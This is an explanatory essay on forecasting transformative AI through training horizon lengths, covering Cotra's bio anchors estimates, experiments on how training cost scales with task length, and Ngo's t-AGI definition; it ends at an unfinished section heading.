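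She gave the genome anchor 10 percent, and her main doubt came from the video game example. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If a model the size she chose for that example needed only one hour-long data point for each byte of the genome, training would cost less than $3 million instead of $200 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complex new skills over several minutes or longer. Their failure is stronger evidence than the absence of a $200 million model, since many laboratories could have afforded the smaller sum, but it still depends on whether they knew what to train.

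### What long-horizon training might look like

If none of the shortcuts worked, developers would have to let models practise for subjective years at a time. Cotra imagined a population of agents competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds. Agents that made useful allies or saw through their rivals' deceptions would earn more reward, putting pressure on all of them to become more intelligent. She thought similar pressure among early humans might explain human intelligence. OpenAI had done something similar on a very small scale with teams of agents that played hide-and-seek and developed strategies nobody had taught them.

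The agents would have to run much faster than people live. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective year would take almost nine hours. People can't react at that speed, so they could take part in only a tiny fraction of the training. The agents would therefore learn mostly from the simulation, which would have to be realistic enough for what they learned to apply in the real world.

### Averaging a mixture of horizons

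Training usually includes feedback over several lengths of time, even for a single task. A StarCraft program uses its reflexes constantly, its tactics several times a game and its overall strategy once. A language model has to learn that a verb agrees with its subject and that a character in a novel should not change eye colour two hundred pages later. Cotra expected models to be best at the skills they practised most often, so a language model would make fewer mistakes in grammar than in the logic of a long story.

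The horizon in Cotra's formula is an average over all the data points, so a few with very long horizons can dominate it. The result depends on how many of these a transformative model needs, and Cotra had heard three views on this.

On one view, transformative AI needs an effective horizon only about as long as the time it takes to read a word. Learning to predict what comes next would teach the model most of the useful concepts, and it could then learn a wide variety of skills with very little extra training. Several researchers she spoke to found this plausible.

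Others thought that a fixed share of the data points, perhaps 1 or 10 percent, would have to be long. If 1 percent last a year, the average is at least three and a half days, even if the rest last only a second. If 10 percent last a year, the average is at least five weeks. Spreading the data points evenly over ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds, gives an average of about three and a half years.

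The remaining view is that skills carry over from each timescale to the next, but only partly. Cotra modelled this with the same ten timescales, each ten times longer than the one before. A share $q$ of all the data points goes to the shortest timescale. The same share of what remains goes to the next one, and so on, with everything left over going to the longest. The average is

$$H = \sum_{i=0}^{8} q(1-q)^{i} \times 10^{i} + (1-q)^{9} \times 10^{9}$$

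With $q = 0.8$, 80 percent of the data points last one second, 16 percent last ten seconds and 3.2 percent last a hundred seconds. About one in two million lasts a billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra gave the results for $q = 0.2$ and $q = 0.8$, and the other rows below follow from the same formula.

| $q$ | Share of data points lasting 32 years | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
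| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.7 | 1 in 51,000 | 7.4 hours |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1 billion | 9 seconds |

Raising $q$ from 0.2 to 0.8 shortens the horizon, and so reduces the estimate of training compute, by a factor of about 150,000. Long data points can greatly increase the average even when they are extremely rare. At $q = 0.8$, the average is 921 seconds, of which 512 come from the one data point in two million that lasts 32 years. At each step up in timescale, the data points become ten times longer, while their number falls by a factor of $1/(1-q)$. The longest timescale therefore contributes the most to the average unless at least nine tenths of the remaining data can stay at each shorter one.

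Nobody had measured $q$, and it could differ from step to step. Skills might carry over well from seconds to hours but badly from hours to months, in which case a forecaster who estimated $q$ from short tasks would put the horizon much too low. When Cotra began her research, she favoured the view that long training dominates, but by the end she was very uncertain. She thought that different intuitions on this point explained much of the disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive.

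### How Cotra chose the probabilities

Cotra started with the evolution anchor, the hypothesis that required the most computation. She thought there was a 90 percent chance that this amount or less would be enough with the algorithms of 2020, and an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be. She then gave 5 percent to the lifetime anchor, 20 percent to short horizons, 10 percent to the genome anchor and 30 percent to medium horizons, for a total of 65 percent. That left 15 of the 80 percent for long horizons.

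The 15 percent is therefore the chance that a model needs long horizons and none of the approaches that require less compute works. This is consistent with her view that long horizons are the natural starting assumption, because she expected developers to find ways around them.

Cotra gave medium horizons the most weight because the shortcuts would have to achieve less to reach them than to reach short ones. Starting from several months, developers would need to shorten the horizon by a factor of 100 to 1,000 to reach hours or days, which she found quite plausible, and by a factor of 100,000 to a million to reach seconds or minutes. She also ruled out amounts of computation that developers had already used by 2020, and reduced the probability of amounts they could easily have afforded. This removed about a tenth of the short-horizon distribution and hardly affected the medium and long ones.

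These probabilities apply to the methods of 2020. Cotra thought it would take years to build the tools and experience that the shortcuts require, so horizons of a few minutes would be more plausible in 2030 or 2040. She wrote that a more accurate model would raise the probability of short horizons over time, but hers kept it fixed.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers both ends of the range unlikely and says that keeping only the middle hypothesis would barely change Cotra's forecast. He rules out horizons of seconds because METR has found that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours. But METR tests finished systems, whereas Cotra's hypothesis is about feedback during training, so a system that does hours of work after learning mostly from one-second data points would be evidence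 for short horizons.

Alexander argues against horizons of years because people can split most projects into parts that take less than a year. He asks whether the average employee stays at an AI laboratory for more than a year. If not, a series of people who each work on a project for a few months can evidently do valuable research. This is a good reason to think that AI systems won't need to do year-long tasks alone, but it does not rebut the argument from evolution, because each new employee arrives with an ability to learn that evolution may have needed whole lifetimes to test.

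## Does learning long tasks take proportionally more training?

The middle of Cotra's long-horizon range is about a million times longer than the middle of her short-horizon range, and she assumed that training a model at the longer horizon would take about a million times more compute. Epoch, which later reviewed the evidence, calls this assumption of proportional growth the horizon length hypothesis.

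### Labelling digits with a longer horizon

One way to test the hypothesis is to lengthen a task's horizon and change nothing else. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, did this with agents that label handwritten digits. At each step, the agent saw a random image from a standard collection called MNIST, chose a label, and immediately received a reward of 1 if the label was right and 0 otherwise. The label did not affect which image came next.

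The obvious way to train such an agent is to judge each label by its own reward. Hilton and colleagues instead made the training procedure credit each label with all the later rewards as well, using a discount rate of $\gamma = 1 - 2/(h+1)$. They varied $h$ from 1 to 256. At $h = 1$, $\gamma$ is 0 and only the immediate reward counts. At $h = 256$, $\gamma$ is about 0.992, and a reward that arrives a hundred steps later still has almost half its weight. (Their $h$ is roughly twice the discount horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ described earlier, so 256 corresponds to about 128 steps.)

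Suppose the agent correctly labels a 7. With a long horizon, the training procedure also credits that label with the results of the next hundred or so answers. If the agent does badly on those, training may make the correct label less likely. These errors average out over many digits, but until then they obscure the label's own effect.

The size of the error follows from the discount rate. The credit for a label is its own reward plus $\gamma$ times the next reward, $\gamma^2$ times the one after that, and so on. A second network learns what the later rewards add up to on average, and the procedure subtracts this, which leaves a random error $\epsilon$ with a mean of zero. Because the digits are independent, the variances of the later rewards simply add up:

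$$\text{Var}(\epsilon) = (\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^6 + \dots)\,\text{Var}(r) = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\,\text{Var}(r) = \frac{1}{4}\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)\text{Var}(r)$$

The last step uses the fact that $\gamma$ equals $(h-1)/(h+1)$. The procedure updates the network along a gradient, its estimate of which direction would improve the answers, and the variance of that estimate is approximately

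$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

$\Sigma$ is the noise that remains when every label gets only its own reward. The second term is the noise from the later rewards. ($\Sigma$ and $\Pi$ are matrices because a network has many parameters, but you can think of them as numbers.) The bracket is zero at $h = 1$. Once $h$ is large, $1/h$ is negligible and each extra step of horizon adds about the same amount of variance.

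If the variance triples, the agent needs three times as many digits for an equally reliable update. The number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore also be a fixed part plus a part that grows in proportion to $h$. For example, with invented numbers, an agent might need a million labels at $h = 1$ and another 20,000 for each unit of $h + 1/h - 2$.

| Horizon $h$ | Labels needed (invented) | Increase if the horizon doubles |
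|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 million | 1% |
| 16 | 1.28 million | 25% |
| 256 | 6.08 million | 84% |
| 4,096 | 82.9 million | 99% |

Doubling the horizon adds almost no training when the horizon is short, but almost doubles the training when it is long. A forecaster who assumed proportional growth from the start would expect the agent in this example to need 256 times as many labels at $h = 256$ as at $h = 1$, but it needs only six times as many.

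Hilton and colleagues measured how many labels their agents needed to get 99 percent of the training digits right. They tried models of many sizes, the largest with about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. The results followed the predicted line closely, though less closely for larger models and shorter horizons. At very short horizons, the number of labels needed fell as $h$ rose, and they suspected that a fault in their training settings caused this.

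Each label takes the same amount of computation, so the number of labels corresponds to the total experience in Cotra's formula, $H \times KP^{\alpha}$. The experiment therefore supports her assumption for long horizons but suggests that it overstates how much more training is needed when short horizons are lengthened. Hilton and colleagues added that it's unclear whether any realistic task has a horizon long enough to make the fixed part negligible.

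Multiplying by $H$ also assumes that the horizon doesn't change $\alpha$, which is how steeply the need for data rises with model size. In Cotra's terms, the fitted $\alpha$ rose from 0.25 at $h = 1$ to about 0.5 at $h = 256$. If the rise were real, large models would need even more data at long horizons than her formula implies. But Hilton and colleagues did not trust the change, because at long horizons the larger models had not trained for long enough to give a reliable fit. Across all their environments, $\alpha$ ranged from about 0.25 to 1.5, which includes Cotra's 0.8, and they warned against relying on the exact values.

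They also trained agents on a one-on-one version of Dota 2. When computation was used efficiently, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on digits with a horizon of 1. They cited earlier work in which learning to generate small images took about 20 times as much training as language, and thought longer horizons were a plausible reason for such gaps. The Dota 2 result shows that the multiplier in Cotra's formula can vary greatly between tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the variation is due to the horizon, because Dota 2 differs from digit labelling in many other ways.

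The main weakness of the digit experiment is that its agents received the reward for each label immediately. Lengthening the horizon only mixed in irrelevant rewards, whereas in a real long task the agent needs the later rewards. Cotra had tried to keep noise of this kind separate from the horizon in her interview with Filan. Hilton and colleagues treated the discount rate as setting only an upper limit on a task's horizon. They speculated that the true length depends on how late the reward comes for whatever the agent is currently learning, and that it may grow during training as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback.

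The agents also didn't need to explore. A random guess at a digit is right one time in ten, so there were always some rewards to learn from. An agent that has to get twenty things right in a row before it receives any reward might never succeed by chance, and the amount of training could grow much faster than the horizon.

### Transfer and curricula

Developers usually avoid starting with the full task. They can first train a model on a different task that teaches some of the same skills (transfer learning), or on gradually harder versions of the same task (a curriculum). In both cases the model learns mostly from short data points and needs only a few long ones. Epoch therefore concluded that using a task's full horizon in the formula would overestimate the compute. It thought the hypothesis might still hold for more direct training, and suggested dividing a training run into phases with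 different horizons and estimating the compute for each.

A forecaster would then need to know the horizon of each phase. In principle, one could infer it from Cotra's formula by training models of many sizes on the task, measuring how much data they need, and treating the horizon as the multiplier that explains the result. Epoch doubted that this would work, because even leading laboratories had published scaling exponents that later turned out to be wrong. If a forecaster extrapolates to a model with a million times more parameters, an error of 0.3 in the exponent changes the data requirement about 60-fold, as much as changing the horizon from a minute to an hour would.

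The alternative is to think about the task and guess how long its feedback takes. In a reply to a commenter, Epoch's reviewer said that this probably gives an overestimate. People who learn to run a company get much of their feedback within days or weeks, from a customer's reaction or a failed negotiation, but nobody knows how to divide the job into such pieces or how much each piece matters. The commenter had split a median of $10^{35}$ FLOP, which they remembered from Cotra's report, into $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second, $10^{14}$ data points and $10^5$ seconds per data point. The reviewer replied that the $10^5$ would be hard to estimate even if data grew exactly in proportion to model size. The reviewer preferred to keep Cotra's broad ranges, perhaps with more weight on short horizons, rather than try to refine them.

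Epoch called both its conclusion and the evidence for it weak. Since then, several groups have trained language models on tasks whose length they could control.

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) made long tasks by chaining school maths problems. In one example, the model works out how much a babysitter earned, uses the answer to set the price of a wallet, and then uses the answer to that problem as the number of pages in a letter. It gets a reward only if the final number is right. *R-Horizon* (2025) also linked existing problems so that later ones depend on earlier answers, and used them to test and train models.

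Motwani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in several ways, using chains of up to five problems. The table gives the percentage of test chains it solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 |
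| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 |

All the methods used the same amount of computation, but only the curriculum clearly improved results on long chains. Training only on the longest chains did not help, even on chains of that length. The curriculum also raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, from 5.1 to 10.5 percent, so the model had learned more than how to handle artificial chains.

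Motwani and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which the reward depends on getting every step right. If a beginner has a 50% chance of getting each step right, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds on a ten-step task, and one in a million on a twenty-step task. Nearly all attempts earn nothing and so give almost no information about how to improve, which makes the number of attempts needed grow exponentially with length. With a curriculum, the AI has almost mastered the first nineteen steps by the time it practises the twentieth, and the number of attempts grows only polynomially (as some power of the length). This analysis addresses the exploration problem that digit labelling left out, and makes Cotra's assumption look optimistic for training that starts directly on a long task.

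Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how the amount of training needed grows with the horizon. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model a list of facts and rules and four possible conclusions, only one of which could be proved. The horizon was the depth of the proof, meaning the number of inferences it takes to get from the facts to the conclusion. The number of training steps needed to reach 90 percent accuracy grew as a power of the depth, where a power of 1 would mean proportional growth.

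| Rules and training | Power | Effect of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple "if-then" rules, all depths mixed | 1.05 | 2.1 times the steps |
| Rules with "and", gradually deeper | 1.33 | 2.5 times |
| Rules with "and", all depths mixed | 1.70 | 3.2 times |
| Rules with "and", deepest only | 2.36 | 5.1 times |
| The richest logic, all depths mixed | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

The number of training steps grew almost in proportion to proof depth when a longer proof meant repeating the same simple step. It grew faster when the rules also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all". Part of the reason may be that a proof twice as deep can contain more than twice as many inferences, because a conclusion with two premises may need a separate proof for each. But deeper problems probably also need longer answers, which make each training step take more computation, and a count of steps doesn't include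 that.

Wang and colleagues found no exponential growth, even when they trained only on the deepest proofs. This may be because a model that guesses among four answers gets a reward a quarter of the time, so it never goes almost entirely without reward, as Motwani and colleagues' model did. Training on a mixture of lengths worked reasonably well for Wang and colleagues but made the model much worse in the school maths experiment. Both studies found that learning long tasks took the least training with a curriculum.

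These differences become huge over the range of task lengths in Cotra's forecast. If a task became a million times longer, the training required would grow by a factor of $10^6$ under proportional growth, about $10^8$ with a power of 1.33, and about $10^{14}$ with a power of 2.36. Nobody has measured the power over a range nearly that wide, or for tasks that take people hours.

### Seconds or decisions?

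Cotra measured horizons in subjective seconds, but recent experiments mostly measure them in decisions. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that follow the same rules and need the same kind of reasoning but take different numbers of actions. Increasing the number of actions alone made training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues traced the instability to exploration, since a longer task gives the agent more chances to go wrong before it earns any reward, and to credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions were responsible for the result.

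*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* found that training became more stable when the agent had fewer decisions to make, according to the paper's lay summary. It helped to let the agent take larger actions that combine several small ones, or to give it subgoals. The agents then did better at Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and navigating websites. Larger actions don't change the puzzle or how long a person would need to solve it, so a horizon measured only in human time would not show the improvement.

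How much training a long task takes also depends on the training algorithm. The usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models raises or lowers the probability of each action. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the only reward comes at the end, the variance of the gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. If nothing else changes, a task that is twice as long then needs twice as many attempts. Each attempt is also twice as long, so the total number of actions taken in training quadruples.

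They compared this with evolution strategies, which make small random changes to all of the model's parameters, let each altered version attempt the whole task, and move towards the versions that did best. This is almost exactly the test in Cotra's definition, which is based on how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped. The noise in the method doesn't explicitly depend on the number of actions. If longer tasks need the same number of attempts, the amount of practice is proportional to the horizon, as Cotra assumed.

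Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on Sudoku boards with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. The model fills in at most one cell at a time and receives a reward only if it completes the board. The methods performed similarly at 5 and 10 cells. At 15, their version of evolution strategies was 12.5 percentage points ahead of the best conventional run, a lead of about four boards, since they used only 32 test boards for each length. The result is consistent with their theory but far too small to establish how either method scales.

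### Mostly short training with a little long

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project and expected much faster progress than Cotra did, objected that developers could train a transformative model mostly on short-horizon data points and add a little long-horizon training. He estimated that this would take about $10^{29}$ FLOP, compared with $10^{36}$ if all the training were long-horizon.

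The two figures differ by a factor of ten million, which is the number of seconds in about four months. If short data points last one second and long ones last four months, the long ones double the cost of the training run once they make up one in ten million. A run with ten trillion short data points would therefore double in cost if it included a million long ones. Kokotajlo's estimate can be right only if "a little" means a very small share of the data points, though a million attempts at a four-month project would still be a lot of practice.

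Cotra had also heard the opposing view from researchers, that a fixed share of the data has to be long-horizon. If that share is 1 percent, the same arithmetic gives about $10^{34}$ FLOP, which is 100,000 times Kokotajlo's figure. Epoch's author leaned towards Kokotajlo's view because developers had so often turned long tasks into short learning problems. Examples include next-word prediction and expert iteration, in which a model learns to imitate the best of its own attempts. But the author also thought that models would probably need some training at longer horizons.

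Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this disagreement in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*. They trained small language models from scratch on invented crafting worlds, where the model combines ingredients into items, and those items into others, until it makes the requested one. Short tasks took 1 to 5 steps, middle ones 6 to 8, and long ones 9 or more. They kept the number of training steps the same, varied the amount of middle and long data, and counted a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded.

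| Training data | Middle tasks solved | Long tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| All short data | 0.8% | 0% |
| All short data, 5% of the middle data | 51.9% | 1.3% |
| All short and middle data | over 85% | 2.7% |
| All short and middle data, 5% of the long data | over 40% | 11.5% |
| All short and middle data, 50% of the long data | over 85% | 78.5% |

After training only on short tasks, the models solved 93 percent of short tasks, fewer than 1 percent of middle-length tasks and no long ones. Adding 5 percent of the middle-length data raised success on middle-length tasks to 52 percent. Long tasks needed more data. With all the short and middle-length data, the models solved 2.7 percent of them. Adding 5 percent of the long data raised this to 11.5 percent, and adding half raised it to 78.5 percent. Using all the long data brought no further improvement.

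Men and colleagues conclude that a small amount of long data activates long-horizon planning. This fairly describes the results on the middle tasks, but solving 11.5 percent of long tasks with eight tries at each is still weak performance. The models were also small and had been trained only on the crafting worlds, whereas a transformative model would start from broad pretraining, which might let it learn more from each long example.

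The experiment varied the length of the task but not the wait for feedback. The models learned by imitating correct solutions one token at a time, so on Cotra's account their horizon was a fraction of a second throughout. They lacked examples of long tasks, and training on an example takes only the computation needed to process its tokens. If that lack is the main obstacle, models could learn long tasks with little computation wherever people have left good records of how they did them. Learning would still take a lot of computation where a model has to learn from its own attempts whether a year-long plan works.

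Long training examples and compute can partly replace each other. Motwani and colleagues also tried curricula with the same total number of maths chains but a larger share of short ones. When the shift was mild, the model did as well as before but had to process more tokens in total. A developer who has few long tasks may accept this, but the extra processing weakens the case for expecting a large saving in compute.

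### How far short practice carries

Having more chances to make a mistake only partly explains why a system that has practised only short tasks might fail at long ones. Before its extra training, the model in the school maths experiment solved 83 percent of single problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved about 69 percent of pairs, but it solved 35 percent.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a similar pattern. After training on four-step tasks, a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed all of them, but only 25 percent of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Even when the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, it chose the right next action only 69 percent of the time in eight-step tasks and 50 percent in sixteen-step ones. Individual decisions were harder for it in longer tasks, perhaps because it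 had more earlier results to track.

Other methods carry over better to longer tasks. Kim and colleagues found that agents trained with fewer, larger decisions did better on longer versions of their tasks. In *Reasoning Cache*, a model learns to continue its reasoning from a summary of its work so far. It was trained with a budget of 16,000 tokens, but its score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 40 to 70 percent when it was given 512,000 tokens at test time. The summaries probably help because they keep each stage of a long solution similar to the short solutions the model has practised.

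Wang and colleagues found that their models could prove conclusions somewhat deeper than any they had practised, but the two trained to the greatest depths, 12 and 14, did no better than guessing at about three times that depth. If the same ratio applied to working time, a model trained on one-hour tasks would be useless on tasks longer than about three hours. AI systems have since completed programming tasks that take people weeks, so either programming has no such limit or developers train on much longer tasks than the usual accounts of their methods suggest.

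*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition under which practice on short tasks should be enough. An agent that has learned to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones if it would choose the same action for the distant goal as for a waypoint along the route. For example, a driver who knows how to get to the motorway has already learned the first part of a journey to another city. Large programming tasks often have such waypoints, but running a company has fewer. The price that brings in the most customers this month may be wrong for a company that wants to be profitable in ten years, and a model can't practise reaching the short-term results that lead to that profit until someone knows what they are.

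## t-AGI: comparing AI with experts who have limited time

Forecasters can also set training aside and ask how long a person would need to do what a finished AI system can do. Andrew Ng (2016), in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, gave business executives such a rule of thumb. Ng (not the Richard Ngo of t-AGI), who led the AI team at the Chinese internet company Baidu, wrote that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person "less than one second of thought", immediately or in the near future. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour in security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

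Ng had supervised learning in mind, in which a system learns from labelled examples to turn an input into a simple response. Such examples are quicker to produce when the task is short. Software that finds people in photographs might need 100,000 labelled pictures. One person could label that many in about 28 hours at one second per picture, but would need 274 years if each example took a day's work.

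The rule left open what AI could do with tasks that take people longer. Chess programs had beaten world champions in games lasting hours well before 2016. Ng was also thinking of a separate system for each task, and he warned that one-second tasks often belong to a larger business process. In his framework, Ngo allows any length of time, compares AI with experts instead of typical people, and asks whether a single system can handle most tasks.

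### What the definition requires

Under Ngo's definition in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a t-AGI is a system that outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have only time t for each one. One commenter took both uses of "most" to mean more than half. If $s_i(t)$ is the share of experts that the system beats at task $i$ when they have time $t$, the condition is

$$s_i(t) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for more than half of all cognitive tasks } i$$

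Experts usually do better with more time, so a system may beat them only when they are rushed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we test a system on five tasks. It beats most experts at chess however long they think. At the other four tasks, it beats them only if their time is limited: up to 3 hours for writing a short article, 40 minutes for diagnosing a patient, 10 minutes for planning a conference, and 2 minutes for working out how an unfamiliar machine works. When the experts have 40 minutes for each task, the system wins at three of the five, so it is a 40-minute AGI.

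The rating depends on which tasks are on the list. If we add Go and draughts, and the system wins at both however long the experts think, it becomes a three-hour AGI without having changed. One commenter asked Ngo how to classify a system that is a one-second AGI at some tasks and a one-day AGI at others. Another replied that the word "most" settles this, but that someone still has to decide what counts as a cognitive task, perhaps by using a fixed procedure in which a language model generates a sample of them. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo used a stricter standard, under which a system must be able to do "pretty much all" relevant tasks of a given length. By that standard, the weakest result determines the rating, so the system in the example is only a 2-minute AGI.

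Real systems are at least as uneven as the invented one. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* (2025) reports an estimate that a forecaster who looked only at chess would have concluded that programs in the early 1990s could do tasks lasting hours or days. When Epoch AI wrote this, AI systems could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. But the best of them completed only a little over 40 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. People completed about 73 percent, with a median time of under two minutes per task.

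"Time t" is also ambiguous. Read literally, it gives experts the same deadline for every task, however long the task normally takes. An expert with one minute to write an article will produce two or three sentences, so even a mediocre language model wins. But Ngo's examples for each length of time are tasks that people can finish in about that long. This reading is more useful, because the literal one lets a system pass at short times merely by typing faster than people do.

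Ngo compares AI with experts because most people have little experience with most tasks. Beating most people at chess or programming means little when most people can barely do either. He doubts that the exact level of expertise matters much.

The time limit applies only to the experts. Ngo doesn't specify how many copies of the AI run or for how long. He suggests that a principled limit on the AI might be some fraction of the world's computing power, but he expects that once AI can do a task, it will almost always need a negligible share. The MirrorCode result described earlier is consistent with this, since the AI system needed only hours for a task that would take a person weeks, and Ngo's definition counts only the person's time.

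Counting the expert's time but not the AI's favours AI most on tasks where answers are easy to check. A system with a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has about a 95 percent chance of proving it within 300 attempts, and it can discard the failures. The expert's false starts use up the allotted time.

### From one second to one year

Ngo illustrates the definition with tasks at six lengths.

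| Time t | Examples of what the system must do better than experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognise objects in images; know what happens if you push a string |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text; blur an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Diagnose a patient; learn the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal; become proficient at a new game |
| 1 month | Found a startup; become proficient in a new field |
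| 1 year | Basically everything |

He places most of the tasks in white-collar jobs at one hour, even though people hold these jobs for decades. A doctor's career consists largely of consultations that each take less than an hour, but a doctor also remembers patients from year to year and gets better at the job. A system could therefore do most of a doctor's tasks without being able to replace the doctor.

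Testing whether a system is a t-AGI may take much longer than t. Two people can each found a startup in a month, but it may be years before anyone knows who did it better. Unless judges can assess the startups early, a test of one-month AGI using this task would take years.

### Groups of people and longer projects

Ngo expects the first 100t-AGIs to be far better than any person at tasks that take only time t. For example, the first system to beat most experts who have 100 minutes would be far better than anyone at one-minute tasks.

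Ngo's prediction requires AI's advantage over people to shrink as tasks get longer, so that a system only slightly ahead at 100 minutes would be far ahead at one minute. The fact that long tasks are made up of short ones isn't enough to support the prediction, because errors accumulate for people too. If a task consists of 100 steps that all have to go right, an AI and a human expert would both need to get each step right 99.3 percent of the time to succeed at half their attempts.

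To describe systems that are better than any individual, Ngo defines a (t,n)-AGI as one that beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. This is a higher standard than t-AGI even when n is 1, because the system has to beat every person instead of most experts. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year. A commenter pointed out that 8 billion people cannot work together on one task, so nobody could run the comparison. The comparison is more practical for groups the size of a company or a research laboratory.

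Ngo's list stops at one year because he thinks longer projects can almost always be divided into parts that people can do without knowing the whole, although he adds that knowing the whole often helps. His example is the proof of Fermat's last theorem. One reader objected that in mathematics, finding the right way to divide a problem is often the hard part. The reader thought that an AI with the ability of an average mathematics student and vastly superhuman speed could probably match a mathematician's work over one year, but not over fifty.

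Splitting jobs into smaller tasks clearly fails if the tasks are short enough. Epoch AI calls it absurd to suppose that a one-second AGI could automate the economy if every job were split into one-second tasks, because each task would depend on a great deal of context from the others, and it would be hard to tell which task caused a bad result.

*Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment with longer turns, in which each participant worked on a mathematics problem for ten minutes and left notes for the next. Participants spent some of the later turns tidying the notes and setting out clear next steps, and the group could not solve some of the problems this way. A newcomer has to read the notes before adding anything, and the notes get longer as the work goes on.

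Longer turns help because each newcomer must first absorb the earlier progress. Suppose this takes two minutes for each hour of progress. After five hours of progress, a newcomer with a ten-minute turn would spend all of it reading, and the work would stop. With one-year turns and the same reading speed, the work could continue until it reached thirty years of progress. Ngo's one-year limit is therefore plausible for many projects, if people can write down what they have learned.

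Steve Newman, a software engineer, doubts that they can. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (2025), he compares two products that he helped to build. Three people made the first version of Writely, which became Google Docs, in about four months. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fixed problems as they arose. Scalyr, a service for analysing large volumes of logs, took dozens of engineers ten years, or roughly 100 person-years. Newman thinks that the skills he had used on Writely would have been inadequate for Scalyr and often a hindrance. At Scalyr, for example, he needed to look at a month's worth of faults and find a single change that would prevent a whole category of them, which he could do only after years of working on the system.

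He also argues that what people learn from each part of a project affects the rest. An engineer may notice something odd about the data while writing one piece of code, and twenty such observations might eventually lead the team to rethink its approach. If a separate AI agent does each piece and then loses its memory, nobody accumulates the observations. Scalyr is a good example of work that needs people who have been there for years, but it doesn't show that every engineer had to stay for all ten years.

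### Why longer tasks should be harder for AI

The framework is useful for forecasting only if longer tasks are generally harder for AI. Ngo gives several reasons to expect this, which he describes as intuitions.

He thinks it is very difficult to stay coherent over time, that is, to pursue a goal without losing track of it. People still struggle with this, even though he assumes that evolution selected strongly for it. A commenter asked whether early humans needed to stay coherent for more than a day. Another replied that they had to plan months ahead to decide where to live and hunt and how to raise children. The first commenter answered that this differs from planning a complex modern project, which depends on abstract thinking that people have had for only about 50,000 years. If that is right, evolution may not have had time to make us good at long projects, so our difficulty with them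 is only weak evidence that AI will find them hard too.

Ngo's next reason applies to language models in particular. A model working on a task reads its own earlier output along with the rest of its input. As an episode gets longer, this text looks less and less like the texts the model learned from, so the model's behaviour becomes less reliable. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post by a researcher with experience at METR, adds that a model that reads its own mistakes may infer that it is the kind of agent that makes mistakes, and then make more.

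If the simplest version of this explanation were right, agents' failure rate should rise as a task goes on. But the same post reports that it falls. This may be partly because the longest runs are on tasks that suit the agent, in which case each run could still get less reliable with time. The falling rate therefore neither supports Ngo's explanation nor rules it out.

Two further reasons concern training. Ngo cites Cotra's report for the claim that training on long tasks takes much more compute. It also takes more real time, so developers can collect less data. In a year, one copy of a system working at human speed could attempt about half a million one-minute tasks or one year-long task. AI can work faster than people on its own, but it still has to wait for customers, laboratory experiments and markets. Both reasons are much weaker if practice on short tasks carries over to long ones.

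He also saw some reasons to expect the network designs of 2023 to be bad at long tasks, but he gave them little weight because he expected researchers to fix the problem.

Long tasks may also be harder for reasons other than their length. *5 Hypotheses* points out that a one-minute programming task might be a single ten-line function, whereas an eight-hour task usually involves design judgements that are hard to score. Longer tasks may also need more specialised knowledge and more skill at deciding how to spend the remaining time. If these are the main obstacles, duration predicts difficulty only because tasks that require judgement and expertise usually take longer. A short task that requires both might then be harder for AI than a long task that requires neither.

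### Quick answers that took years to learn

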